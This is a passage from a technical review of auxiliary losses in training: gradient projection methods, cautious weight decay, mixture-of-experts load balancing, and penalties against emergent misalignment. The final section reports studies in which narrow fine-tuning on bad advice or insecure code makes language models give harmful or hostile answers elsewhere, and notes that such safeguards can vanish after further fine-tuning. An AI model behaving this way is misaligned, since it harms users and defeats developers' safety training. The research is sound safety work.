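∇g − (∇g·∇f/‖∇f‖²)∇f.

PCGrad (2020) treats the two losses symmetrically. When their gradients conflict, it removes from each one its component along the other, then adds the results. Otherwise, it adds the gradients unchanged.

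This symmetry means that PCGrad doesn't protect the primary loss. *Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) reports that PCGrad provably either minimises the sum of the losses or ends at a point where the gradients are opposite. Both projections are zero at such a point, so the run can stop there whatever the weight. In the one-parameter example, every θ strictly between 0 and 10 is such a point. A run that starts at θ = 5 stays there, with a primary loss of 25, whereas minimising the plain weighted sum with λ = 0.1 would bring θ to 9.09.

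A one-sided version leaves ∇f unchanged and projects only ∇g. The dot product of its update direction with ∇f is always at least ‖∇f‖², so with exact gradients and small enough steps, its limit points are stationary points of f. In the one-parameter example, the projected auxiliary gradient is zero and the run goes to 10.

The guarantee applies to plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each coordinate, which can turn perpendicular directions into conflicting ones. Suppose ∇f = (1, 1) and the projected auxiliary gradient is (1, −1). If the optimiser multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the primary gradient alone lowers f at a rate of 11, but the auxiliary gradient reduces this rate by 9 at an auxiliary weight of 1. At a weight of 2, the combined step would raise f.

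### Projecting against a running average

Hsieh and colleagues aim for the minimiser of f with the lowest auxiliary loss. Their method, Bloop, always projects the auxiliary gradient, even when it agrees with the primary gradient, and steps along

∇f + λ[∇g − (∇g·∇f/‖∇f‖²)∇f].

To first order, this step lowers f as much as ordinary gradient descent on f. Even if g = −f, the projection removes all of ∇g, leaving only gradient descent on f.

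They prove that if this direction is nearly zero, then ∇f is nearly zero too, and ∇g is close to Hv for some vector v. The proof assumes that the Hessian H changes smoothly and that the distance to the nearest stationary point is at most proportional to ‖∇f‖. The condition on ∇g means that g has no slope along directions in which f has no curvature. In a valley, g must therefore be stationary along the valley floor. At an isolated minimum where H is invertible, any ∇g satisfies the condition, so the result guarantees only that ∇f is nearly zero.

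Since λ no longer affects which points are stationary, a developer can choose a large λ without moving the optimum. In the straight valley, with a step size of 0.1, projection at λ = 1 takes 14 steps to cover 95% of the distance along the valley floor, while the weighted sum at λ = 0.001 takes about 15,000.

All this requires a good estimate of ∇f, but the noise in a small-batch gradient can be much larger than ∇f. Projecting against such a gradient removes the component of ∇g along an essentially random direction. Hsieh and colleagues show that, with p parameters and equal noise in all of them, this removes 1/p of ∇g on average. For a model with ten million parameters, the average result is the weighted sum with λ reduced by one part in ten million.

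Bloop therefore projects against a running average of past primary gradients. Each step updates this average to 1 − ρ times its old value plus ρ times the new batch's gradient. The average must adapt faster than the parameters move, so ρ should exceed the step size η. Under standard assumptions about smoothness and noise, and with suitable choices of η and ρ, the mean of ‖∇f‖² over T steps is at most a constant times T^(−1/4). If f satisfies the PŁ condition, the expected excess primary loss approaches a level of order η^(1/3). These guarantees are weak. Reducing the bound on ‖∇f‖² tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many for the standard SGD bound.

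Hsieh and colleagues tested Bloop on image classifiers, a translation model and a small language model. The language model's primary loss was computed on 30 million web documents and its auxiliary loss on 20,000 news articles. Bloop achieved better trade-offs between the two losses than the weighted sum in most experiments, but not when one network classified two separate image collections. PCGrad and a similar projection rule, Dynamic Barrier, behaved much like the weighted sum in every experiment. Bloop did just as well with ρ = 0.9, which leaves most of the noise in the average. With ρ = 0.001, the average was out of date and both losses were worse.

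### Bargaining weights

Another family of rules recomputes the weights of the losses at every step. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, treat each loss as a player that gains when the update follows its gradient. Their method, AuxiNash, gives loss i a preference p_i and picks the direction d, of length at most 1, that maximises

Σ p_i log(d·∇ℓ_i),

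where ℓ_i is the loss and the step subtracts a multiple of d. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a loss's gain approaches zero, so every step lowers all the losses to first order.

The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular, the solution's component along each has length √p_i, regardless of the gradients' lengths. For example, preferences p_1 = 0.9 and p_2 = 0.1 give components of 0.95 and 0.32. Multiplying a loss by 100 doesn't change the solution, which removes the scale problem of a fixed λ.

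AuxiNash also learns the preferences. Every 25 steps, it estimates how changing each preference would affect the primary loss on a separate batch, and adjusts the preferences to lower that loss. The estimate uses the same implicit differentiation as the first-order formula, with an approximate inverse Hessian.

For smooth losses, and under a technical assumption about the gradients, Shamsian and colleagues prove that a subsequence of the parameters converges to a Pareto stationary point and that all the losses converge to their values there. Every stationary point of the weighted sum is also Pareto stationary, so the theorem does not favour the primary loss. In the one-parameter example, no direction lowers both losses when the parameter is between 0 and 10, so the method would stop immediately if it started there. Any protection of the primary loss must come from the learned preferences,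 for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Cautious weight decay

A one-line change to weight decay can restore the stationary points of the original loss. Ordinary decoupled weight decay subtracts ηλθ at each step, separately from the optimiser's own update. It acts as a penalty under SGD and as a constraint under Lion.

Lion constrains the weights because it combines weight decay with an update that uses only the sign of a smoothed gradient. At a fixed point, each coordinate satisfies sign(∂f/∂θ_i) + λθ_i = 0, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. A coordinate where f still has a slope must equal 1/λ or −1/λ, whichever is in the direction in which f falls. Where f has no slope, the coordinate can lie anywhere between these limits. For Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, the constraint limits the matrix's largest singular value to 1/λ.

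Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed cautious weight decay, which applies the decay to a coordinate only if the optimiser's update u has the same sign as the parameter:

θ_i ← θ_i − η(u_i + λθ_i) if u_iθ_i ≥ 0, and θ_i ← θ_i − ηu_i otherwise.

The step subtracts u, so when u and the parameter have the same sign, the optimiser is already moving the parameter towards zero. The decay can speed up this movement but never opposes movement away from zero.

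The proof for gradient descent with very small steps takes one line. Here u = ∇f, and the rate of change of the primary loss is

df/dt = −‖∇f‖² − λΣ max(0, θ_i ∂f/∂θ_i) ≤ 0.

The right-hand side is zero only where ∇f is zero, so the limit points are stationary points of f for every λ. For SGD with momentum, Lion, Muon and Adam, Chen and colleagues replace f in this argument with a quantity that also depends on the optimiser's internal state. They also prove a convergence rate for Adam with finite step sizes, under additional assumptions.

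In the one-parameter example, a run that starts at 0 moves away from zero, so the decay stays off until the run reaches 10. A run that starts at 20 moves towards zero, so the decay speeds it up until it reaches 10. With ordinary decay, both runs would end below 10.

If f has a valley of minimisers, cautious decay keeps moving along it as long as it can shrink some coordinates without enlarging others. It can therefore end at a different minimiser from the one that a vanishing squared penalty selects. In the straight valley x + y = 2, a run at (3, −1) moves to (2, 0), because both coordinates shrink in magnitude on the way. It stops there because moving on towards (1, 1), the minimiser that the penalty selects, would enlarge y. Any point between (2, 0) and (0, 2) can be an endpoint, so the result depends on the starting point.

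The argument above assumes exact gradients. When noise dominates the update, the update's sign matches the parameter's sign about half the time, so the rule acts on average like ordinary decay at half strength, and some of the shift would return. Momentum reduces the noise by averaging over recent steps, which may be one reason a test based on the optimiser's update worked better than one based on the current gradient.

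That comparison comes from billion-parameter language models that Chen and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. The table lists the models' validation losses.

| Decay rule | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with tuned λ | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious, with the same λ | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Sign test on the current gradient | 2.75 | 2.74 |
| Random choice of coordinates | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |

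The random rule skipped as many coordinates as the cautious rule, so applying less decay does not explain the improvement. Random skipping is on average equivalent to weaker ordinary decay, so it is odd that it did worse than both tuned decay and no decay.

The gain was much smaller in separate runs at 338 million parameters. Cautious decay lowered the loss from 3.0136 to 3.0059 with one learning-rate schedule and from 3.0101 to 3.0014 with another. Combining it with AdamC, a version of AdamW that corrects how decay interacts with the schedule, lowered the loss from 3.0087 to 2.9915. Cautious decay improved on ordinary decay for AdamW, Lion and Muon at all three sizes tested, up to two billion parameters.

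These losses do not measure how far ordinary decay moved the optimum. Training without decay has the same stationary points as cautious decay, yet its loss was 0.14 higher with AdamW and 0.20 higher with Muon. Most of the benefit must therefore come from faster progress or from which solution training reaches. In runs with 986 million parameters, training without decay had a lower loss midway but levelled off early and ended with a higher loss and the largest parameters.

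### How often gradients conflict

In recent measurements on large models, gradients conflicted in about half of all steps. In *AcrossVAM2.0*, Wu and Hong (2026) fine-tuned a video generator with five billion parameters. The primary loss concerned the video itself, and the auxiliary loss trained the model to predict how points on visible surfaces move. In the last 100 of 1,000 steps, the two gradients conflicted in 41.25%, 57.5% and 52.5% of updates across three runs, with mean cosines of 0.0016, −0.0039 and −0.0031.

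Wu and Hong conclude that positive and negative interactions cancel on average, and that developers should handle conflict at each step instead of relying on a small fixed weight. But two unrelated gradients would also conflict half the time. Over 100 independent steps, the share of steps with conflict would usually fall between 40% and 60%, as it did in all three runs.

*The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures gradient conflict in a model that writes reports on medical images, with auxiliary losses for tasks such as classifying diseases. The gradients conflicted 53.8% of the time, which the paper presents as confirmation that the tasks intrinsically conflict. That share alone doesn't establish this, because it is close to one half and measures only how often the gradients opposed each other, not how strongly.

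Measured gradients that conflict about half the time do not show that the losses are compatible either. Suppose a run is at the mixed minimum, where the true cosine is −1, and the noise in each coordinate of the primary gradient has a standard deviation ten times the norm of ∇f. If the auxiliary gradient is exact and the noise is equal in all directions, the measured gradients conflict 54% of the time. With ten million parameters, the mean measured cosine is about −0.00003. If the true cosine were +1, the figures would be 46% and about 0.00003.

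The true angle between two gradients can sometimes be estimated despite noise. Du and colleagues point out that when the gradients share a component in every coordinate, the noise averages out over many coordinates and the cosine becomes easier to estimate. Near a minimum of f, however, the primary gradient shrinks while the noise from individual examples usually remains, which makes the cosine harder to estimate. Averaging gradients over many steps, or computing them on the full training set, would make the estimate more reliable.

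Wu and Hong also compared one-sided projection with training on the auxiliary loss without projection. They measured tracking error by following points forwards through a generated video and back. Compared with training on the primary loss alone, adding the auxiliary loss reduced this error by 0.0085 without projection and by 0.0071 with it. Sharpness improved in all three runs with projection but in only two without it, which is consistent with some protection of the primary task. The protection was incomplete, since the model with projection scored 0.202 on a standard measure of distance from real videos, where lower is better, compared with 0.182 for the model trained on the primary loss alone.

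### Comparisons with a plain weighted sum

Many of these rules need a separate gradient for each loss, which takes extra memory and time. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that simply adding the losses matched or beat specialised optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement-learning problems when combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. Its analysis suggests that many of the optimisers act partly as regularisers, which would explain why ordinary regularisation can replace them.

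Hsieh and colleagues explain projection-based rules differently. If noise turns projection into a weighted sum, one would expect the two to give equal results, and the remedy is a better estimate of the primary gradient.

Shamsian and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Kurin and colleagues' finding, though they are not a direct reply to it. In one experiment, networks labelled each part of a street scene, with two related tasks as auxiliaries. In another, an image classifier learned from 5,000 labelled examples and two auxiliary tasks that need no labels. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the first experiment and the classifier's accuracy for the second.

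| Method | Street scenes, overlap (%) | Image classification, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary loss only | 48.6 | 79.3 |
| Plain sum | 37.7 | 83.2 |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 37.5 | 83.1 |
| PCGrad | 39.1 | 82.7 |
| AuxiNash | 52.5 | 87.0 |

AuxiNash did best on both problems. PCGrad and the rule of Du and colleagues stayed close to the plain sum, even on street scenes, where the auxiliary losses lowered performance by about ten points. With exact gradients, the rule of Du and colleagues could end only at stationary points of the primary loss, so its 11-point drop shows that this guarantee can mean little in a noisy run of limited length.

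The plain sum in this comparison gave every loss a weight of 1. AuxiNash adjusts for gradient lengths, so some of its advantage may come from better weights rather than from resolving conflict. Comparing it with a sum that uses carefully chosen weights would be a stricter test.

Zhang and colleagues also report gains over weighted sums. Their rule raised clinical accuracy across eight existing systems by an average of 2.3% on one dataset and 1.9% on another. It finds a direction that avoids conflict, rescales it to at least the length of the weighted-sum gradient, and mixes some of the original gradient back in. The rescaled update is zero wherever the full gradient of the weighted sum is zero, so the rule does not move the optimum of the weighted sum. Any improvement must come from the path training takes or the point where it stops.

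Projection made a large difference in a setting with almost no noise. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) trained a network to infer the rules of planning problems, such as stacking blocks, from examples of states before and after each action. The primary loss measured errors in predicting the next state. The auxiliary losses favoured rules with as few effects and as many preconditions as possible, to choose among rules that predict equally well. Reiter and colleagues combined the gradients with PCGrad so that correct predictions would always take precedence.

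With PCGrad, 56 of 70 runs learned the rules exactly. Without it, 5 did, compared with 7 when there were no auxiliary losses. The correct rules in this problem predict every training example perfectly, so the noise in the primary gradient should largely disappear near the solution, and projection can then work as intended. The auxiliary weight still mattered, since no more than 49 runs recovered the rules when a single weight was used for all the planning problems.

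## Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores every expert sub-network for each token. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 768 experts per layer and K between 3 and 10, so only about 1 billion of the 18.9 billion parameters process any one token.

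Without some correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a failure called routing collapse. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the primary loss, so it cannot improve. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes a cycle in which the router sends more tokens to the better-trained experts and so trains them even more. Uneven use also slows training, because experts usually run on different processors and the other processors must wait for the busiest one.

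### The balancing loss

The usual remedy is the auxiliary loss

g = n Σ s_i P_i,

where n is the number of experts, s_i is expert i's share of all the router's choices, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. The shares add up to 1, and so do the probabilities. Since s_i is a count, it has no useful gradient, so training treats it as a constant and changes only P_i. The slope of g with respect to P_i is n·s_i, so the busiest experts come under the most pressure.

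Replacing s_i with P_i gives a smooth version of the loss, n Σ P_i². To minimise it while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, add a Lagrange multiplier ν and set the derivatives of

n Σ P_i² − ν(Σ P_i − 1)

to zero. This gives 2nP_i = ν for every expert, so all the P_i are equal to 1/n. The function is convex, so this is its minimum, where g = 1. If the primary loss is lowest with uneven routing, g has a slope there, and by the stationarity condition every positive weight moves the optimum.

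Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* that balanced routing does not globally minimise the version of the loss with counts. For example, suppose the router sends 60% of tokens to expert 1, assigning it a probability of 0.51 for each, and sends the rest to expert 2 with a probability of 1. The average probabilities are then 0.306 and 0.694, and g is 0.92, whereas an even split of tokens always gives 1. Training can therefore lower this loss by reducing the router's probabilities for the busier expert, without evening out the load.

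### An uneven optimum

Suppose a layer has two experts and the primary loss is lowest when expert 1 handles 70% of the tokens. Let p be its share, and take f = (p − 0.7)² and the smooth balancing loss g = 2[p² + (1 − p)²]. Setting the slope of f + λg to zero gives

p = 0.5 + 0.2/(1 + 4λ).

| λ | Share of expert 1 | Excess primary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.9% | 0.0000006 |
| 0.01 | 69.2% | 0.00006 |
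| 0.1 | 64.3% | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 0.0256 |
| Exact balance | 50% | 0.04 |

As in the earlier examples, the excess grows like λ² when λ is small, so a small weight raises the primary loss very little. If the primary loss were flatter, the split would move further but the loss would rise less.

### Balancing without a gradient

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a method that controls the load without adding a term to the training loss. The AI company DeepSeek later used it for its V3 and V4 models. It works as follows:

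1. Give every expert a bias, which starts at zero.
2. For each token, add the biases to the router's scores and choose the K experts with the highest sums.
3. Weight the outputs of the chosen experts by their original scores, without the biases.
4. Update the model on the primary loss, treating the biases as constants.
5. Count the tokens that each expert received in the batch. Raise the bias of every expert below the average by a small step, usually 0.001, and lower the bias of every expert above it by the same amount.

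For example, suppose K = 1 and a token's scores are 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.55 for expert 2. If expert 1 stays overloaded and expert 2 underloaded, the gap between their biases grows by 0.002 per batch. After 26 batches the token goes to expert 2, whose output is still weighted by 0.55.

The biases depend only on earlier batches. If they depended on the current text, later tokens could affect the routing of earlier ones and so leak information about what the model has to predict.

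A balancing loss has wider side effects than the bias update, which changes only the biases. Jiang and colleagues point out that the loss's gradient reaches every parameter, so evening out the load in layer 10 can change a network in layer 1.

Balancing with biases still requires equal load, even though it removes the auxiliary loss's gradient. In the two-expert example, the biases keep changing until the split is 50/50, where the excess primary loss is 0.04, higher than with the auxiliary loss at any finite λ. Gradient projection would instead leave the split at 70/30. The biases also affect the other parameters indirectly, because routing determines which tokens each expert learns from.

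### What the theory proves

Han and Zhong show that the biases act as Lagrange multipliers. For a batch of T tokens, the problem is to maximise the total score of the chosen experts, with K experts for each token and exactly KT/n tokens for each of the n experts. Each bias is the multiplier for one expert's equal-load constraint, and each update is a single step towards a solution. The solution balances the load with the smallest possible reduction in total score, but a high total score does not guarantee a low primary loss.

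They prove that with fixed scores, no ties and a small enough step, every expert's load eventually comes within n − 1 tokens of the target and stays there, where n is the number of experts. For their experiments with 64 experts, K = 6 and batches of 262,144 tokens, this would mean within 63 tokens of a target of 24,576.

The theorem requires a very small step size. For any two experts, each token has a gap between its two scores, and the step must be less than half the smallest difference between two tokens' gaps. With scores between 0 and 1 and that many tokens, the step must be below 0.000004, so the usual 0.001 is at least 260 times too large.

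Another theorem covers scores that vary randomly from batch to batch. If the scores are independent and come from fixed distributions, and the step size at batch n is proportional to 1/n, the total shortfall relative to the best fixed biases grows at most logarithmically with the number of batches. Neither theorem covers a router that is still learning, and neither bounds the language-model loss.

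### Balancing over larger batches

How strongly balancing discourages specialisation depends on how many tokens developers count together when they measure balance. Suppose half of all training sequences are code and half are prose, and the best routing sends all code to one expert and all prose to another. Over the whole dataset, each expert receives half the tokens, so the best routing is also perfectly balanced. But within a single sequence, one expert receives every token, and g is 2 instead of 1.

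Under this specialised routing, the smooth balancing loss computed on a batch of B randomly chosen sequences averages 1 + 1/B, which is 2 for one sequence, 1.25 for four and 1.016 for 64. In general, the average includes n times the sum of the variances of the P_i between batches, so with small batches the loss penalises routing that varies with the subject, even when the experts are used equally overall.

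Wang and colleagues measured how load balance changes with batch size, meaning the number of samples the hardware processes together. With biases, the load became steadily more even as batches grew, while with a balancing loss the improvement levelled off. They did not report perplexity in this test, so the results do not show whether larger batches lower the primary loss.

### Measured effects on language-model loss

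The original comparison by Wang and colleagues used a balancing loss with a weight of 0.001. Replacing it with biases lowered validation perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. Each change is a reduction of about 0.006 in cross-entropy loss. Balance also improved. In the smaller model, the busiest expert's load fell from 72% above the average to 4% above it.

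Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison with 768 experts and 120 billion training tokens. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 steps for the balancing loss and for the biases of Wang and colleagues. Overload is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average.

| Experts per token | Loss, balancing loss | Loss, biases | Overload, balancing loss | Overload, biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
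| 3 | 1.7527 | 1.7426 | 148% | 73% |
| 5 | 1.7378 | 1.7280 | 103% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.7180 | 1.7121 | 69% | 44% |

The balancing loss raised perplexity by 0.6% to 1.0% compared with balancing by biases. Its weight was 0.05, but its formula omits the factor n and counts shares differently, so in the notation above λ was only about 0.0002 with three experts per token and 0.00065 with ten.

The runs with the balancing loss had a higher primary loss and a less even load, so their extra loss was not simply a tradeoff for better balance. Side effects of the balancing loss's gradient on the rest of the model are a plausible cause. The comparison does not show how far either method moved the optimum, because it includes no run without balancing.

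Biases can also leave the load very uneven for a while. With three experts per token, the busiest expert in one layer briefly received 211 times the average load. Jin and colleagues reduced this peak to 15 times the average by making each bias update proportional to the load error and adding a further correction whenever the imbalance grew. The final loss was the same to four decimal places.

Increasing the balancing weight did not always improve balance. Jin and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 at a constant learning rate 2.3 times the usual peak. The loss rose from about 2.01 at a weight of 0.05 to about 2.45 at 0.50. At 0.50, the busiest expert received more than 50 times the average load. In the runs at 0.10 and 0.50, some experts received no tokens, and both runs ended early. At global minima, a larger weight cannot raise the auxiliary loss, so these results probably reflect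 unstable training and are weak evidence about where the optimum lies.

Han and Zhong found a different relation between loss and balance when they tuned several methods on models with 1 billion parameters. The balancing loss gave the most even load but the highest validation loss, 3.690 compared with 3.654 for the original biases. A bias step that shrank with the square root of the batch number gave the lowest validation loss, 3.646, and the least even load. These runs processed about 26 billion tokens from a collection of roughly 100 million words, so the differences may partly reflect overfitting to repeated data.

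Li and colleagues found smaller effects in models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They compared balancing weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without biases, and no combination was clearly best with up to 128 experts.

They found that the biases harmed performance with more experts, and they suggest that a step of 0.001 was too large. With 512 experts, the average routing probability is about 0.002, so each step is about half the average score. Jin and colleagues used the same step with 768 experts without harming performance, possibly because their router computes each score separately with a sigmoid function, so the scores need not shrink as the number of experts grows.

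Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, got better results with the balancing loss than with biases. Across seven language benchmarks, a 746-million-parameter model averaged 54.0% with the loss and 50.8% with biases, and a 10.3-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% with the loss and 64.3% with biases. They suggest that their small batches may have disadvantaged the biases, but the gap at the larger size remained after they tuned the biases with a larger batch.

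Benchmark scores can also move differently from the language-model loss. Jin and colleagues trained a 69.9-billion-parameter model on 560 billion tokens with each method, and it averaged 58.1% on benchmarks with the balancing loss and 58.5% with routing biases. The evidence does not establish that biases are always better, and the details of the set-up seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

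### When balancing lowers the primary loss

In practice, a balancing loss can lower the primary training loss if a collapsed router is stuck at a poor solution. It raises the probabilities of idle experts, which then receive tokens and start to learn. If the primary loss is already at its global minimum, no auxiliary loss can lower it further.

Li and colleagues report that the weakest balancing, a weight of 0.0001 without biases, gave the worst results at every scale, and they suggest it was too weak to even out the load. But in one figure caption they identify a weight of 0.01 with biases as the exception among otherwise similar settings, so the evidence is less clear than the text implies.

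Teng and colleagues' training method gives extra weight to experts with high losses. When they removed the balancing loss from it, the benchmark average fell from 55.2% to 54.5%. This suggests that balancing helped, but changing another setting made about as much difference.

The amount of balancing that helps can also change during training. When Jin and colleagues continued training on new data, biases that kept adjusting at the full rate gave the highest language-model loss. Frozen biases gave a lower loss but, in the 768-expert model, left the busiest expert with seven to eight times the average load. Adjusting the biases at a thousandth of the full rate reduced this to about 2.4 times, and the loss stayed within 0.001 of the frozen-bias run during the second half of the continued training.

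Balancing the load across experts does not ensure that they learn different things. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds two losses to the balancing loss. One penalises similar activations among the experts chosen for the same token, and the other encourages tokens to follow consistent paths of experts from layer to layer. Adding both lowered perplexity by up to about 2.7% compared with balancing alone.

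## Auxiliary losses that protect alignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers to questions outside that task, as in the earlier case of a model trained on code with hidden security flaws. When narrow harmful examples make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, researchers call this emergent misalignment. To prevent it, developers can add an auxiliary loss that penalises changes outside the task. The primary loss f is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and the auxiliary loss g measures the unwanted change.

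Making a model safer can reduce its other abilities, and this loss is called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. When the safety term is the auxiliary loss, the corresponding measure is the excess primary loss, or the drop in the score on the fine-tuning task.

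### A narrow solution and a general one

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ask whether a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

Plain fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects until only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice still left the model generally misaligned. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

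A KL penalty worked better. For each medical example, Soligo and colleagues had another language model write a parallel one on a different subject, such as finance. During training, they penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on these parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The network can therefore represent a narrow solution, even though training without the penalty finds a general one.

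To find out why, they trained narrow and general versions of three small additions to one layer of the model: a single vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They rescaled each addition to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the medical data. Even at its best size, the narrow version had a higher loss than the general one.

The penalised model therefore has a positive excess primary loss. This differs from a flat valley, where a tiny weight selects among minima that are equally good on f. Here the mixed loss favours the narrow solution only if

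λ > (f_narrow − f_general)/(g_general − g_narrow).

The narrow solution's loss may be higher because it has to recognise medical questions, and cross-entropy is very high when it fails to. Suppose the general solution gives every token of the bad answers a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.36. The narrow solution gives each token 0.9 when it recognises the subject and 0.001 when it doesn't, so if it misses 5% of the time, its average loss is 0.45. If g is 0.5 for the general solution and 0 for the narrow one, the threshold for λ is about 0.18.

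The narrow solution also needed a larger norm, so it lay further from the original model in parameter space. A penalty on parameter distance would therefore favour the general solution, the opposite of what a developer wants. However, the general solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, on both medical and general questions.

Adding random noise to the trained parameters raised the loss of the narrow solution faster in every set-up, which suggests that f curves more steeply around it. But if the noise was proportional to the size of the addition, the narrow solution's larger norm may explain part of the difference.

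When Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model went back to the general solution and became misaligned again. In the earlier double-well example, a run stays in its well when the weight returns to zero, but here there was either no barrier or one low enough for gradient noise to cross. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution, which is consistent with this explanation. Protection from such a penalty may therefore disappear when someone fine-tunes the model further without it.

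Some models trained with weaker penalties gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. With stronger penalties, scaling did not bring the misalignment back. The weaker penalties had evidently shrunk the general direction without removing it, much as weight decay shrinks a coordinate without making it zero. A test that counts only clearly misaligned answers can therefore show 0% well before the underlying shift is gone.

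### How robust the phenomenon is

Emergent misalignment depends strongly on the form of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

They also dispute the finding that different harmful datasets push models in the same direction. The misalignment directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. The general solution is therefore probably not one fixed direction that a single penalty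 could block for every dataset.

The spread of misalignment is partly predictable. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and only the layer where the relation was strongest. Still, it suggests that a penalty needs to cover prompts near the fine-tuning data as well as distant ones.

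In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative minimum without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push training into a different minimum. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Across models and datasets, misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. This supports the view that misalignment comes with a better fit to the data, but the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, so the results do not rule out a better one.

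Experiments that reverse misalignment need to control for differences between the datasets, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky data no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky data misaligned the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the change in behaviour did not consistently come with the abrupt change of direction in the adapter's parameters that earlier work had linked to its onset.

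### Four safeguards and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to protect a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during fine-tuning on four harmful datasets. Four of their methods are:

- **KL penalty.** It penalises divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data themselves.
- **Feature distance.** It penalises the squared distance between the internal activations of the two models.
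- **Safe projection.** After training, it projects the adapter onto directions derived from an aligned model's weights.
- **Mixed-in safe data.** It adds ordinary helpful conversations to the fine-tuning data.

The KL penalty shows the trade-off most directly. The table gives the results for bad medical advice.

| λ | Misaligned general answers | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
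| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

The model hardly learned the narrow task at the penalty weights that eliminated general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the penalty on data about other subjects. A KL penalty on the fine-tuning data opposes every change that lowers f, whereas one on other subjects opposes only the part of the change that spreads to them. The two experiments used different data and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

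Training on a harmful task tests whether a safeguard lets a model learn narrowly, but providers mostly care how much the safeguard hurts performance on harmless tasks. To measure this, Kaczér and colleagues used algebra problems with swapped operator meanings and reading questions in Faroese. The table shows these results beside the medical ones.

| Safeguard | Misaligned general answers | Swapped operators, correct | Faroese, correct |
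|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Feature distance, λ = 1 | 20.2% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Safe data, 5% | 4.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Selected safe data, 5% | 1.5% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the algebra scores are averages over three difficulty levels. With the KL penalty, the model scored no better on the altered algebra than before fine-tuning, but it did learn Faroese, so how much the penalty hinders learning depends heavily on the task.

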